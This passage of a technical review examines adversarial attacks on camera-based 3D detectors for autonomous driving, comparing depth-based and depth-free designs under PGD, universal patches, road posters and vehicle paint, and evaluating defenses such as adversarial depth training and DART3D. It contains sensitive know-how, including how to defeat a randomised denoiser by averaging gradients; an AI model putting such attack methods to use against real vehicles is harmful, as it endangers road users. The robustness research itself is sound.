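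PGD-Det's robustness results are especially suspect because its training code blocks the gradient through the geometric depth calculation. Switching to AutoPGD does not fix this, because it uses the same incomplete gradient. PGD-Det's first place under AutoPGD could reflect the missing gradient instead of better depth estimation. Removing the block and repeating the attack would show whether it does.

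Xie and colleagues' universal patches also fail the transfer check for several detectors. Gradient masking can cause such failures, but so can a poorly optimised attack. In either case, the detector's true worst score is lower than the published one.

### Clean history and attacked history

BEVDepth4D, which adds features from one earlier frame to BEVDepth, has the highest average NDS under attack in the study by Xie and colleagues. It scores 0.2144, while the multi-frame BEVFormer-Base scores 0.1445. But Xie and colleagues did not perturb BEVDepth4D's earlier frame, so half of the model's input was not attacked.

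| Detector | Frames attacked | Single-frame version | Multi-frame version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth-R50 | current only | 0.1493 | 0.2144 |
| BEVDet-R50 | current only | 0.1069 | 0.1586 |
| BEVFormer-Base | all | 0.1585 | 0.1445 |
| BEVFormer-Small | all | 0.1315 | 0.1593 |

Without earlier frames, BEVFormer-Base is slightly ahead of BEVDepth-R50. With them, it is far behind, but only because of the different attacks.

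Xie and colleagues use the drop in BEVFormer-Base's score to argue that errors accumulate when an attack continues over several frames. But BEVFormer-Small's score rises by 21% even though every frame is under attack. Its single-frame version is so weak on clean images, with an NDS of 0.2623 against 0.4786 for the multi-frame version, that even a corrupted history seems better than none.

Under a continuous attack, the error in BEVFormer's BEV features, measured against their clean values, rises from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stays between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. If only the eleventh frame is attacked, the error in that frame is 0.16 instead of 0.22, so clean earlier frames reduce it by about a quarter.

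*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues, tests BEVDet and its multi-frame version, BEVDet4D, on equal terms. The team, which includes two of the researchers behind the original comparison, put patches on cars and pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. BEVDet had an AP of 0.22 for cars and 0.14 for pedestrians without an attack, and zero for both with one. BEVDet4D kept an AP of 0.15 for cars and 0.08 for pedestrians when the patches appeared only in the latest frame, but it also fell to zero when they appeared in every frame.

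The protection came from the clean frame and disappeared once the attacker could alter that frame too. The test does not cover BEVDepth4D, and simulated images differ from those in nuScenes, but there is little reason to expect BEVDepth4D's 0.2144 to hold under the same attack. A sticker on the back of a van would also appear in the previous frame, and *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes the attack on all frames as closer to real conditions.

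### A fairer test

A fair test of depth needs detectors that differ in nothing else. A Lift-Splat detector makes this possible, because one can change how it obtains its depth weights and leave the rest alone. Three versions would be enough to start with:

| Version | Depth weights | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| A | equal for all depths, with no depth branch | a depth-free detector with a BEV grid |
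| B | learned from the detection loss | BEVDet |
| C | learned with LiDAR supervision | BEVDepth without its other two changes |

Comparing A with B would test whether a depth branch makes a detector easier to fool, and comparing B with C would test whether more accurate depth helps. All three should have the same backbone, starting weights, training schedule, class balancing and BEV grid. Each should be trained several times with different random seeds to allow for chance. Repeating the experiment at 704 × 256 and 1408 × 512 pixels would show whether the results depend on image size.

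Version A would do worse than the others on clean images, which would complicate any comparison under attack. Reporting the whole curve from ε = 0 upwards would help, as would comparing A with an early checkpoint of B or C that has the same clean mAP. If A scored higher than this checkpoint under attack, the depth branch would be the likely reason.

The attacked and clean scores should come from the same frames. If running the full validation set takes too much compute, four frames from each of its 150 scenes would give 600 frames. That is more than seven times as many as the mini set has, and they would come from a much wider range of places. Resampling whole scenes would then show how much the result depends on which scenes were chosen.

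The budget ε should be set in raw pixel values from 0 to 255, because detectors rescale their input differently. Budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 would cover the range in which the current rankings change. With steps of ε/4, PGD can reach the edge of the budget in four steps and use the rest to improve the perturbation. It should run for 10, 50 and 200 steps with several random starts, alongside AutoPGD and an attack transferred from the other two versions. If 200 steps do much more damage than 50, the attack has not reached its full strength.

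Each attack should be run separately against three targets: the class, the distance along the camera ray, and the whole training loss. Current comparisons omit the distance target. Targeting the whole training loss would also let the attack create false boxes. For each frame and target, the test should keep the perturbation that raises the loss the most, then compute the scores from the frames with those perturbations.

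Multi-frame versions need two results, one with only the current frame attacked and one with every frame attacked. The public code should specify the exact version of every detector. According to the repository for the original study, *BEV Attack* (Xie, Li and colleagues), the official BEVDet code has changed and may no longer match the code used in the study.

The results should include NDS, AP at each match distance, recall for each class and the number of false boxes. If C beats B under the distance attack, and the gain is mainly in AP at 0.5 and 1 m, accurate depth makes the predicted positions of objects more robust. If C beats B only under the class attack, LiDAR supervision has probably improved the features in some other way. If A beats both at equal clean accuracy, the depth branch is a weakness even when the detector has learned to use it well.

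## Whether the ranking holds for reusable and physical attacks

The same printed sticker must work at different distances, from different angles and in different light, and the attacker rarely knows which detector the approaching car uses. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls transfer between models the most critical hurdle for practical physical attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue, 2026) notes that researchers usually craft physical patches for a single model, and these patches work poorly on unseen detectors.

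Let L(δ, s) be the loss that a pattern δ causes in a situation s, meaning one object in one frame. Then

max over δ of the average of L(δ, s) ≤ average of the max over δ of L(δ, s)

The left side represents the best reusable patch, and the right side represents the best patch for each frame. Suppose pattern A cuts a car's confidence score to 0.1 at 10 m but only to 0.7 at 20 m, and pattern B does the reverse. An attacker who can switch patterns gets 0.1 at both distances, while one who must use the same pattern at both gets an average of 0.4.

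A detector can do well against reusable patches either because no single pattern fools it everywhere, or because such a pattern exists but the attacker's optimiser failed to find it.

### One pattern for a class or a drive

Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of reusable patch, with full access to each detector. For class patches, they optimised one pattern of 100 × 100 pixels for each object class and resized it to fit every object of that class. For time-consistent patches, they kept each object's 3D patch the same for a whole drive. These are the results, out of 100, for patches covering 5% of the object:

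| Detector | Depth | Class patch, mAP | Class patch, NDS | Time-consistent, mAP | Time-consistent, NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | implicit | 19.8 | 35.9 | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| DETR3D | implicit | 15.5 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 28.3 |
| FCOS3D | one value per object | 14.5 | 22.2 | 11.9 | 20.6 |
| BEVDepth | depth branch, LiDAR-supervised | 8.3 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| BEVDet | depth branch | 3.6 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 12.7 |

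The order is the same in every column. The depth-free detectors come first and BEVDepth beats BEVDet, as both claims about depth predict. Under PGD, by contrast, DETR3D had a lower mAP than BEVDepth at most budgets, and BEVDepth's lead over BEVDet disappeared as the attack grew stronger.

Using one patch pattern for all objects of a class, instead of a new patch for every object in every frame, weakens the attack much more against some detectors than others. BEVFormer's mAP is four times as high with class patches as with new ones (19.8 against 4.9), and DETR3D's is 2.6 times as high, but BEVDet's rises only from 3.0 to 3.6.

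BEVDepth's lead over BEVDet also grows with the size of the class patches, up to a point. Its mAP is 14% higher on clean images, 36% higher with 1% patches, 75% higher with 2% patches and more than twice as high with 5% patches. With 10% patches the lead drops to 2.4 against 2.0, and both detectors have failed. (FCOS3D's published scores at 10% are identical to those at 5%, which is probably a misprint.)

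BEVDepth's lead over BEVDet under time-consistent patches depends on image size, which weakens it as evidence that accurate depth improves robustness. When the images are twice as wide and high, the lead shrinks from 5.0 NDS points to 1.6, with BEVDepth at 20.5 and BEVDet at 18.9. The 1.6-point lead is smaller than the 2.9-point gap between them on clean images, and each model keeps about 46% of its clean NDS. LiDAR supervision seems to help mainly when the images are small, perhaps because distance is then harder to infer.

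DETR3D's advantage over BEVDepth is less sensitive to image size under time-consistent patches than under PGD at ε = 0.5. Larger images close only about a quarter of the NDS gap between the two models under the patches, but most of it under PGD.

Any patch also hides part of the object, an effect that random patterns would measure. Zhu and colleagues report no results for random patterns, but Xie and colleagues do. They trained a patch with PGD-Det on nuScenes and tested it on KITTI, where it lowered PGD-Det's score on objects of moderate difficulty from 54.5 to 37.2. A random pattern of the same size lowered the score to 44.4, so more than half of the drop required no optimisation.

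Random patterns also seem to hurt depth-based detectors more. On nuScenes, Xie and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.3014 for DETR3D with random patches, 14% below its clean score. The loss was 21% for PETR, 30% for BEVDepth and 36% for BEVDet. These percentages are rough because the clean scores were measured on more scenes, but the mismatch affects all four detectors. Some of the gap between the families in the table above may therefore reflect ordinary sensitivity to clutter and occlusion, like the gap in snow.

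### How much BEVFormer's memory contributes

The results for reusable patches partly conflict with the bird's-eye-view (BEV) explanation. BEVFormer outperforms DETR3D at every patch size in both tests, even though it uses a BEV grid. The explanation still fits the convolutional detectors, since FCOS3D has a higher mAP than BEVDepth and BEVDet.

Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's success to its memory of earlier frames. They suggest that the stored features disturb the averaging of gradients over many images, which makes a universal patch harder to optimise. To test the role of memory, they compared BEVFormer with their static, single-frame version of it, and BEVDet4D with BEVDet. These are the NDS values with 5% patches:

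| Detector | Memory | Class patch | Time-consistent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | yes | 35.9 | 35.0 |
| BEVFormer, static | no | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| DETR3D | no | 29.5 | 28.3 |
| BEVDet4D | yes | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| BEVDet | no | 15.4 | 12.7 |

Memory adds 3.0 points to BEVFormer's result with class patches and 4.7 with time-consistent ones. These gains make up roughly half of its lead over DETR3D in the first test and 70% in the second. Even without memory, BEVFormer, which uses a grid, stays ahead of DETR3D.

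Some of those points may not come from protection against the attack, because using earlier frames also raises NDS on clean images. BEVDet4D scores 5.9 and 4.8 points higher than BEVDet under these patches, but Xie and colleagues measured an 8-point lead for the same design over BEVDet with no attack.

A later experiment gives a more direct view of BEVFormer's memory. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes scenes and optimised one set of colours to make the detector overlook the cone in many scenes. With ordinary colours, BEVFormer's highest confidence in a traffic cone within 1 m of the true position averaged 0.79. With adversarial colours, it fell to 0.10 if the earlier frames contained the same adversarial cone, and to 0.24 if they contained the ordinary one.

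So clean earlier frames help BEVFormer, as they helped BEVDet4D. Cui and colleagues also ran the optimisation without passing gradients through BEVFormer's memory. The resulting cone still cut the confidence to 0.13, so ignoring the memory weakens the attack only slightly. This result doesn't support the idea that memory makes a reusable attack much harder to optimise, at least for a single type of object seen by one camera.

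The static BEVFormer also provides the best available comparison for the depth branch, because it and BEVDepth both use one frame and a BEV grid. It leads BEVDepth by about 12.5 points in both tests, and image size can explain only part of this gap. Judging by its size and clean scores, the BEVFormer in this study is the small version, which takes 1280 × 720 images. These have only 28% more pixels than the images used by the enlarged BEVDepth, which still scores 20.5 to BEVFormer's 30.3 under time-consistent patches.

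I think this is the strongest single result for depth-free designs, but I have two reservations. First, the models differ in more than depth estimation. BEVFormer is a Transformer with a ResNet-101 backbone, while BEVDepth is a convolutional network that, judging by its parameter count, uses the smaller ResNet-50. Second, the attacker optimised each patch against its target model, so BEVFormer could appear robust only because its patch was poorly optimised.

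### Patches made on another detector

Xie and colleagues trained their universal patches to make a detector call every object a car, and every car a pedestrian. The table shows how each patch affects each detector. It gives the fall in mAP relative to a random pattern of the same size, in per cent, which removes most of the effect of hiding part of the object:

| Patch trained on | FCOS3D | PGD-Det | BEVDet | BEVDepth | PETR | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
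|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 70 | 65 | 47 | 41 | 73 | 25 | 22 |
| PGD-Det | 55 | 65 | 38 | 53 | 28 | 18 | 16 |
| BEVDet | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| BEVDepth | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| PETR | 23 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 51 | 13 | 9 |
| DETR3D | 19 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| BEVFormer | 12 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The patch trained on FCOS3D does the most damage overall, and the models it affects least and most are both depth-free designs. BEVFormer and DETR3D lose about a quarter of their mAP or less, while PETR loses 73%, more than FCOS3D itself. BEVDet and BEVDepth fall between these extremes. The depth branch alone cannot explain this order.

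Shared training does not explain this either. If it did, FCOS3D's patch should have worked better on DETR3D, which probably started from FCOS3D's weights, than on PETR-R50, which did not. PETR's attention to every part of the images may again be the weakness.

A more serious problem in the table is that BEVDepth, BEVDet, DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer all lose more to the patch trained on FCOS3D than to their own. BEVDepth loses 7% to its own patch, 41% to FCOS3D's and 53% to PGD-Det's. All the patches have the same size and can contain any colours, so an attacker with full access to BEVDepth could have used the FCOS3D pattern. The optimiser returned a patch several times weaker than that, which means it failed to find a strong attack on BEVDepth.

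Optimising patches through these detectors evidently worked poorly, perhaps because of gradient masking or because the training settings suited only the monocular detectors. Xie and colleagues conclude that BEVDet and BEVDepth "show reduced susceptibility to universal patch attacks". Their low losses to the weak patches support this conclusion, but their losses of 38% to 53% to the patches from FCOS3D and PGD-Det do not.

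The summary scores for this attack inherit the problem. DETR3D's published black-box mAP of 0.2708 is the mean of its scores under all seven patches and the random pattern, including the patch trained on DETR3D itself. Most of those patches barely work, so the mean mostly records how well a detector copes with a square of clutter. The lowest score for each detector is more useful:

| Detector | mAP with a random patch | Lowest mAP | Most harmful patch |
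|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.3014 | 0.2266 | FCOS3D |
| BEVFormer | 0.2816 | 0.2205 | FCOS3D |
| BEVDepth | 0.2380 | 0.1128 | PGD-Det |
| BEVDet | 0.1924 | 0.1018 | FCOS3D |
| PGD-Det | 0.2546 | 0.0879 | PGD-Det |
| FCOS3D | 0.2379 | 0.0724 | FCOS3D |
| PETR | 0.2515 | 0.0683 | FCOS3D |

DETR3D and BEVFormer have about twice the mAP of BEVDepth here, so their advantage holds under this measure too. But the study includes no well-optimised patch made directly on either model, and such a patch might do much more harm.

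The case for accurate depth is weaker under these attacks. BEVDepth's lead over BEVDet falls from 24% with random patches to 11% at each detector's lowest score. Under the patch from PGD-Det, BEVDet has the higher mAP (0.1186 against 0.1128), but not the higher NDS. The two detectors may also have different backbones, because the paper gives BEVDet's as ResNet-50 in one place and ResNet-101 in another. The paper is also inconsistent about whether BEVFormer had its memory.

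All seven patches are designed to attack the predicted class rather than the position of the box, so the table cannot show whether a reusable pattern could corrupt a detector's distance estimate.

Zhu and colleagues optimised their class patches through each target detector in a similar way, so the anomaly also matters for their results. If gradients through DETR3D and BEVFormer are poor for optimising patches, then the 15.5 and 19.8 points of mAP that these detectors kept overstate their robustness. Testing the patch optimised on FCOS3D against the other four detectors would have been a simple way to check this.

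### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies examine physical conditions more closely, but none of the three below compares depth-based with depth-free detectors fairly. All three leave out DETR3D and PETR, and none attacks BEVDepth, so they provide no evidence on whether accurate depth helps.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, placed posters on the road to make detectors report a vehicle where there was none. This is the kind of error that redundant BEV features should encourage, but all the tested detectors have a BEV grid. The posters measured 2 × 4 m, lay 7 to 10 m from the car and resembled ordinary road surface. An attack succeeded if a false box appeared within 2 m of the poster's centre. The table also gives the results for a conspicuous poster from earlier work:

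| Detector | Backbone | Road-style poster | Conspicuous poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet | Swin-Tiny | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D | ResNet-50 | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D | Swin-Tiny | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer | ResNet-50 | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer | Swin-Tiny | 37.3% | 83.9% |

Among detectors with the same backbone, BEVFormer does best in every column. It leads BEVDet by around 20 points with the road-style posters, but it leads the multi-frame BEVDet4D, which is the better comparison, by only 2 to 5 points. Every detector fails more than 80% of the time against the conspicuous poster. That poster is also the more reusable attack, because the same pattern is used in every scene, whereas the road-style posters in the table were adjusted to each scene using the target's gradients.

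BEVFormer may report fewer false vehicles simply because it reports fewer vehicles overall. In this study its clean mAP with ResNet-50 was 26.7, against 31.7 for BEVDet, even though its images had about twice as many pixels. A poster with an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, without any adversarial optimisation, fooled BEVDet 30.4% of the time and BEVFormer 6.3%.

Posters made for BEVFormer rarely fooled the BEVDet models, with success rates as low as 2.4%, while posters made for one BEVDet model fooled others in that family at least 8.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that detectors with and without per-pixel depth may respond to different content. The backbone also matters. Posters made on BEVDet with Swin-Tiny fooled the BEVDet4D model with the same backbone 25.5% of the time, but the one with ResNet-50 only 10.5% of the time. An attacker who does not know the target's design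 would therefore have to guess its backbone as well as whether it has a depth branch.

They also printed a poster and tested it on a detector trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. This confirms that the attack works in the physical world, but the test did not compare detector families.

The traffic cone attack by Cui and colleagues is less informative about depth. Of its three targets, only BEVFormer relies on cameras alone, while BEVFusion and DeepInteraction also use LiDAR. Changing the cone's colours lowered detection confidence by 87% for BEVFormer, 17% for BEVFusion and 95% for DeepInteraction, although the limit on colour changes was only a fifth as large for BEVFormer. BEVFusion has a depth branch and lost the least confidence, but its LiDAR data still showed the cone's original shape.

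The vehicle paint tested by Lyu and colleagues comes closest to a physical comparison of models with and without a depth branch. All the detection models they tested in simulation were versions of BEVFormer, but their three models for mapping vehicles include both designs. The paint halved the overlap score of Lift-Splat-Shoot, which has a depth branch, and reduced the scores of Cross-View Transformer and SinBEVT, which have none, by 50% and 52%.

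Paint optimised on BEVFormer might work better against other depth-free models. The same tests also included five paint patterns designed for ordinary 2D detectors, which don't have this bias. The strongest, CNCA, lowered Lift-Splat-Shoot's score by 40% and the other two models' scores by 34% and 37%. For each of the other four patterns, the three models' score drops were within seven percentage points of one another. If the depth branch makes a model easier to fool with paint, the effect is small.

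Lyu and colleagues then covered a full-size Audi with their pattern and photographed it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They counted a success when a detector found the car in plain paint but not in camouflage:

| Detector | CNCA paint | Paint trained on BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-Small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50, class-balanced | 35.0% | 42.1% |

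The ordinary BEVDet failed more often than BEVFormer-Base, even though the attackers had optimised the paint on BEVFormer-Base. This agrees with the claim about depth-free detectors. But some of BEVDet's failures could be errors of distance rather than missed cars. The test required the predicted and true boxes to have an intersection over union of at least 0.5, and a box of the right size fails if it is displaced along the car's length by more than a third of it. The published rates do not separate the two kinds of failure.

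Class-balanced training cut BEVDet's failure rate from 64.4% to 42.1%, below that of either BEVFormer model. With only 150 samples per paint job, a difference of five or seven points could be chance, but a 22-point difference is less likely to be. Changing how often rare classes appeared in BEVDet's training affected the failure rate more than switching to a detector without a depth branch.

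## Whether accurate depth stays accurate under attack

The claim that accurate depth makes a detector robust is based on depth errors measured on clean images. BEVDepth's more accurate depth estimates protect it only if they stay accurate when an attacker changes the images, which errors on clean images do not measure.

### Clean error and shift

Let d(x) be the depth a network estimates for an object in image x, d* the true depth and δ the perturbation. The error under attack has two parts:

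d(x + δ) − d* = [d(x) − d*] + [d(x + δ) − d(x)]

The first bracket is the clean error, and the second is the shift that the attack causes. Ordinary training reduces the clean error but puts little pressure on the shift, because the training images contain no adversarial perturbations. For a small budget, the largest possible shift is roughly

ε · Σ |∂d/∂xᵢ|

where the sum runs over all pixel values. The shift therefore depends on how steeply the estimate changes with the pixels, and a network can give the right answer on a clean image whatever that slope is.

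Suppose two networks both correctly estimate that a car is exactly 30 m away. The sum is 0.4 m per pixel level for the first network and 5 m for the second. An attack with ε = 1 can push the first estimate to 30.4 m, where the box still matches at every nuScenes threshold, and the second to 35 m, where the box matches at none.

A model's existing depth error and the shift caused by an attack can also offset each other. In tests by He and colleagues, Monodepth2 placed vehicles in night-time nuScenes images 11.2% too close on average before any lens scratches were simulated. Scratches optimised to make vehicles look further away shifted the estimates by 8.5% of the true distance, leaving them only 2.7% too close. Judged by the final error alone, this attack would seem to improve accuracy, although it moved the estimates a long way.

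### Depth inside an attacked detector

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report the depth error inside BEVDepth during an attack. The RoboBEV study examined how BEVDepth's depth predictions changed, but only under natural corruptions. BEVDepth's lead over BEVDet under attack therefore does not show that its depth stayed accurate. The attack may have ruined both detectors' depth estimates, and BEVDepth may have stayed ahead because of its other advantages.

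The measurement would be simple because the depth weights are explicit and LiDAR supplies the true distances. It would need to include both how far the attack shifts the depth estimates and their final error. BEVDepth's relative error of 0.23 on clean images could rise tenfold and still be below the 3.03 of a similar detector without LiDAR supervision. BEVDepth would then have the lower final error even though the attack had shifted its estimates much further.

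He and colleagues did measure the estimated distance under attack for FCOS3D and PGD-Det, the other pair behind the accuracy claim. PGD-Det's average shift was within about half a percentage point of FCOS3D's, by day and by night and in both directions. Its more elaborate depth estimation made almost no difference to how far the scratches moved its boxes. This result doesn't support the claim, but it is a weak test because the two detectors also had similar average errors on the clean images.

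### Strong recent depth models

Newer depth networks are much more accurate than Monodepth2, and Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested whether nine of them are also stable. They generated 38 artificial scenes, each containing a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the object's material. This gave 13,693 variations. The average error in the table is relative to the true depth, and instability measures how much that error varies between versions of the same scene. Lower is better for both:

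| Depth model | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| MoGe | 1.46 | 0.31 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.69 | 0.29 |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| Depth Anything | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| Marigold | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| MiDaS | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| ZoeDepth | 2.42 | 0.41 |

The three least accurate models are also the least stable, and across all nine models the correlation between error and instability is about 0.9. Part of this correlation arises because small errors have less room to vary. The correlation is much weaker among the six most accurate models. Depth Pro has the lowest error but is less stable than UniDepthV2, Depth Anything V2 and Metric3D V2. When the camera rolled to one side, Depth Pro again had the lowest error, but its instability of 0.50 was the highest of all nine.

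Changing the focal length affected the models most, while lighting changes had little effect. Swapping an object's material, the test closest to repainting a car, had an intermediate effect.

These results provide little evidence about how accurately a model estimates the distances a 3D detector needs. Before scoring a prediction, Nugent and colleagues rescaled it to fit the true depths of the object. If a model placed every point of a car 10% too far away, the rescaling would remove the error, but a detector with the same error would place a car 30 m away 3 m too far back. They also did not test driving scenes.

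The changes were not chosen to fool the models either, and stability under ordinary changes can be a poor guide to stability under attack. He et al. compared random and optimised scratches on the same night-time images. Random scratches made md4all place vehicles 3.3% closer on average and Monodepth2 7.8% closer, so md4all appeared steadier, although shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages. Optimised scratches caused larger shifts in md4all in both directions. It placed vehicles 32.4% closer or 23.0% further away, compared with 29.1% and 8.5% for Monodepth2.

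*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence about ordinary image changes. It tested general-purpose backbones such as DINOv2, on which Depth Anything is built, on images altered by nine common edits, including blur, fog and JPEG compression. The edits made depth estimates worse, and the squared depth error rose roughly linearly with how far an edit moved the image's features. An attacker can search for changes that move those features much further than fog does.

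There is less adversarial evidence on these models. The projected-light attack by Kusakabe and colleagues, which partly succeeded against the small version of Depth Anything v2, did not use the model's gradients. Their optimiser tried patterns in the real scene and kept the most damaging ones. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a stronger digital test on 648 indoor images, which used ten steps of PGD at ε = 8 to maximise the gap between true depth and the estimates of a model built on DINOv2. Running the same test on driving images, without rescaling the estimates, would show whether the newest models' distance estimates stay more accurate under attack than Monodepth2's.

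### Training depth networks on attacked images

Adversarial training reduces the shift directly. It normally requires the correct answers, but many depth networks learn from video or stereo images without any measured depths. A way around this comes from Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*. The group had previously made the patches that hid vehicles from PointPillars. Their training method repeats four steps:

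1. It pastes a flat picture of a car into two views of the same street, at a known distance and angle, so that the car's position is consistent between them.
2. It changes up to a tenth of the car's pixels in the first view, by any amount, to make the car look further away.
3. The network estimates depth from the attacked view, and the method uses this depth to rebuild the first view from the second.
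4. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt view and the original, unattacked one.

The rebuilt view is correct only if the depth is correct. With a focal length of 700 pixels and two cameras 0.5 m apart, a car 7 m away shifts by 50 pixels between the views. If the attack makes the network estimate 14 m, the method uses a shift of only 25 pixels and copies the wrong part of the second image. The resulting distortion gives the network an error signal without any measured distance.

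Cheng and colleagues applied this to Monodepth2 and compared it with other kinds of adversarial training. The clean column gives the average error on KITTI, and the others give the shift each attack caused, both in metres. The PGD budget of 0.1 equals 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Monodepth2 training | Clean error | Attack on 10% of pixels | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.13 | 6.08 | 11.68 | 2.71 |
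| View rebuilding | 2.16 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 0.39 |
| Estimated depths as labels | 2.16 | 0.94 | 2.53 | 1.35 |
| Contrastive, with PGD examples | 3.22 | 0.96 | 2.66 | 0.50 |

This is the clearest evidence that accuracy on clean images and stability under attack are separate properties. The original network and the one trained by view rebuilding have almost the same error on clean images, but the attack on a tenth of the pixels shifts the original's depth estimates 24 times as far. The contrastive version, which learns to produce similar features for clean and attacked images, is about 50% less accurate than the original on clean images, yet its estimates shift far less under every attack in the study.

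The attacks were white-box, meaning that each network faced perturbations computed with its own gradients, but one result suggests that stronger attacks were possible. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a tenth of the pixels using a pattern computed on the network trained on estimated depths, the view-rebuilding network's depth estimates shifted by 0.29 m, slightly more than the 0.25 m from a pattern computed on the view-rebuilding network itself. An attacker with full access could have used the transferred pattern, so 0.25 m understates the worst case. The gap is small, and the training still clearly helped. Large perturbations still had some effect. PGD with ε = 0.2 shifted the hardened network's estimates by 3.46 m, compared with 17.10 m for the original.

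*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) extends the method to other depth networks and reports the same improvement from 6.08 to 0.25 m. Cheng and colleagues did not test a 3D detector. A pseudo-LiDAR system should benefit most from this training, since its detector receives only the estimated points. In BEVDepth, the training could make the depth weights more stable, but an attacker could still corrupt the feature vectors that those weights place on the map.

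### DART3D

Li and colleagues trained a complete detector on attacked images. Their method, DART3D, builds on Iterative Deterioration of Perception (IDP), the attack from their *AdvMono3D* paper that switches between the 2D, 3D and depth losses at every step. During training, the attack runs for three steps with a budget of ε = 3 and a step size of 2, so each image gets only one step against depth.

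Even that step need not move the estimated depth. The detector predicts a depth D and an uncertainty σ for each object, and the depth loss is

L_depth = (√2/σ) · |D − d*| + log σ

With an error of 1 m and σ = 1, the loss is 1.41. If the attack halves σ and leaves D unchanged, the loss rises to 2.14. The attack can thus succeed by making the detector overconfident about an existing error.

DART3D also adds a denoiser, a small network R that tries to clean the image before detection. For each batch of training images, the procedure computes the perturbation δ and then makes a random choice with equal odds. Half the time it leaves the denoiser out and trains the detector on the attacked image, minimising L(x + δ, y). The other half, it minimises

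‖R(x + δ) − (x − δ)‖ + L(R(x + δ), y)

where y stands for the true boxes and L for the detector's combined loss. The denoiser's target is x − δ instead of the clean image x. If the attack raised a pixel from 100 to 103, the denoiser should return 97. Since δ was chosen to raise the loss, its opposite should lower it, so the target is an image in which the objects are slightly easier to detect than in the original. The denoiser also runs at random when the finished detector is in use, so that an attacker cannot know whether a given image will pass through it.

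Li and colleagues used KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, about half for training and half for testing. They also trained four existing monocular detectors on the same kind of attack. The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, in per cent:

| Detector | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, normal training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
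| GUPNet | 16.44 | 13.60 | 1.04 | 4.93 |
| MonoDLE | 12.26 | 10.06 | 0.86 | 4.76 |
| MonoDDE | 16.31 | 13.43 | 0.74 | 5.16 |
| DID-M3D | 17.11 | 13.16 | 1.37 | 5.97 |
| DART3D | – | 14.91 | – | 8.00 |

Adversarial training lowered the four existing detectors' precision on clean images by 17% to 23%, a much larger drop than Monodepth2's. The drop for DART3D is uncertain because the table has no normally trained version of it. Its clean score is 9% below that of GUPNet, whose backbone and output design it follows. Under attack, DART3D scores higher than the other detectors, but still less than half of what a normally trained DID-M3D scores on clean images.

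DART3D's advantage may also depend on the attacker not adapting to the denoiser. Without the denoiser and the randomness, its precision under attack was 3.88. Adding either one raised it by at most 0.12 points, while adding both raised it to 8.00. Li and colleagues also found that precision was higher when the attacker guessed wrongly about the denoiser.

An adaptive attacker does not have to guess. The denoiser is either on or off, so the attacker can compute the gradient for both cases and follow the average:

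½ · ∇L(x + δ, y) + ½ · ∇L(R(x + δ), y)

Averaging gradients in this way only doubles the work per step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it to break several randomised defences, but Li and colleagues do not report such an attack, so the score of 8.00 may overstate DART3D's robustness. They also report no depth errors, so the better detection under attack could come from steadier depth, steadier 2D detection or both.

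### When LiDAR measures the distance

A detector with LiDAR shows what would happen if an image attack could not touch the depth measurements at all. The laser returns stay the same whatever the attacker does to the pixels. Zhu and colleagues attacked two such detectors, TransFusion and BEVFusion, with ten steps of PGD on the camera images alone. The last column is the part of NDS that comes from the five error terms, out of a possible 50 points:

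| Detector | ε | mAP | NDS | From the error terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 37.3 |
| TransFusion | 1 | 48.7 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| TransFusion | 8 | 28.3 | 51.3 | 37.2 |
| BEVFusion | 0 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 37.2 |
| BEVFusion | 1 | 30.7 | 50.1 | 34.8 |
| BEVFusion | 8 | 7.5 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
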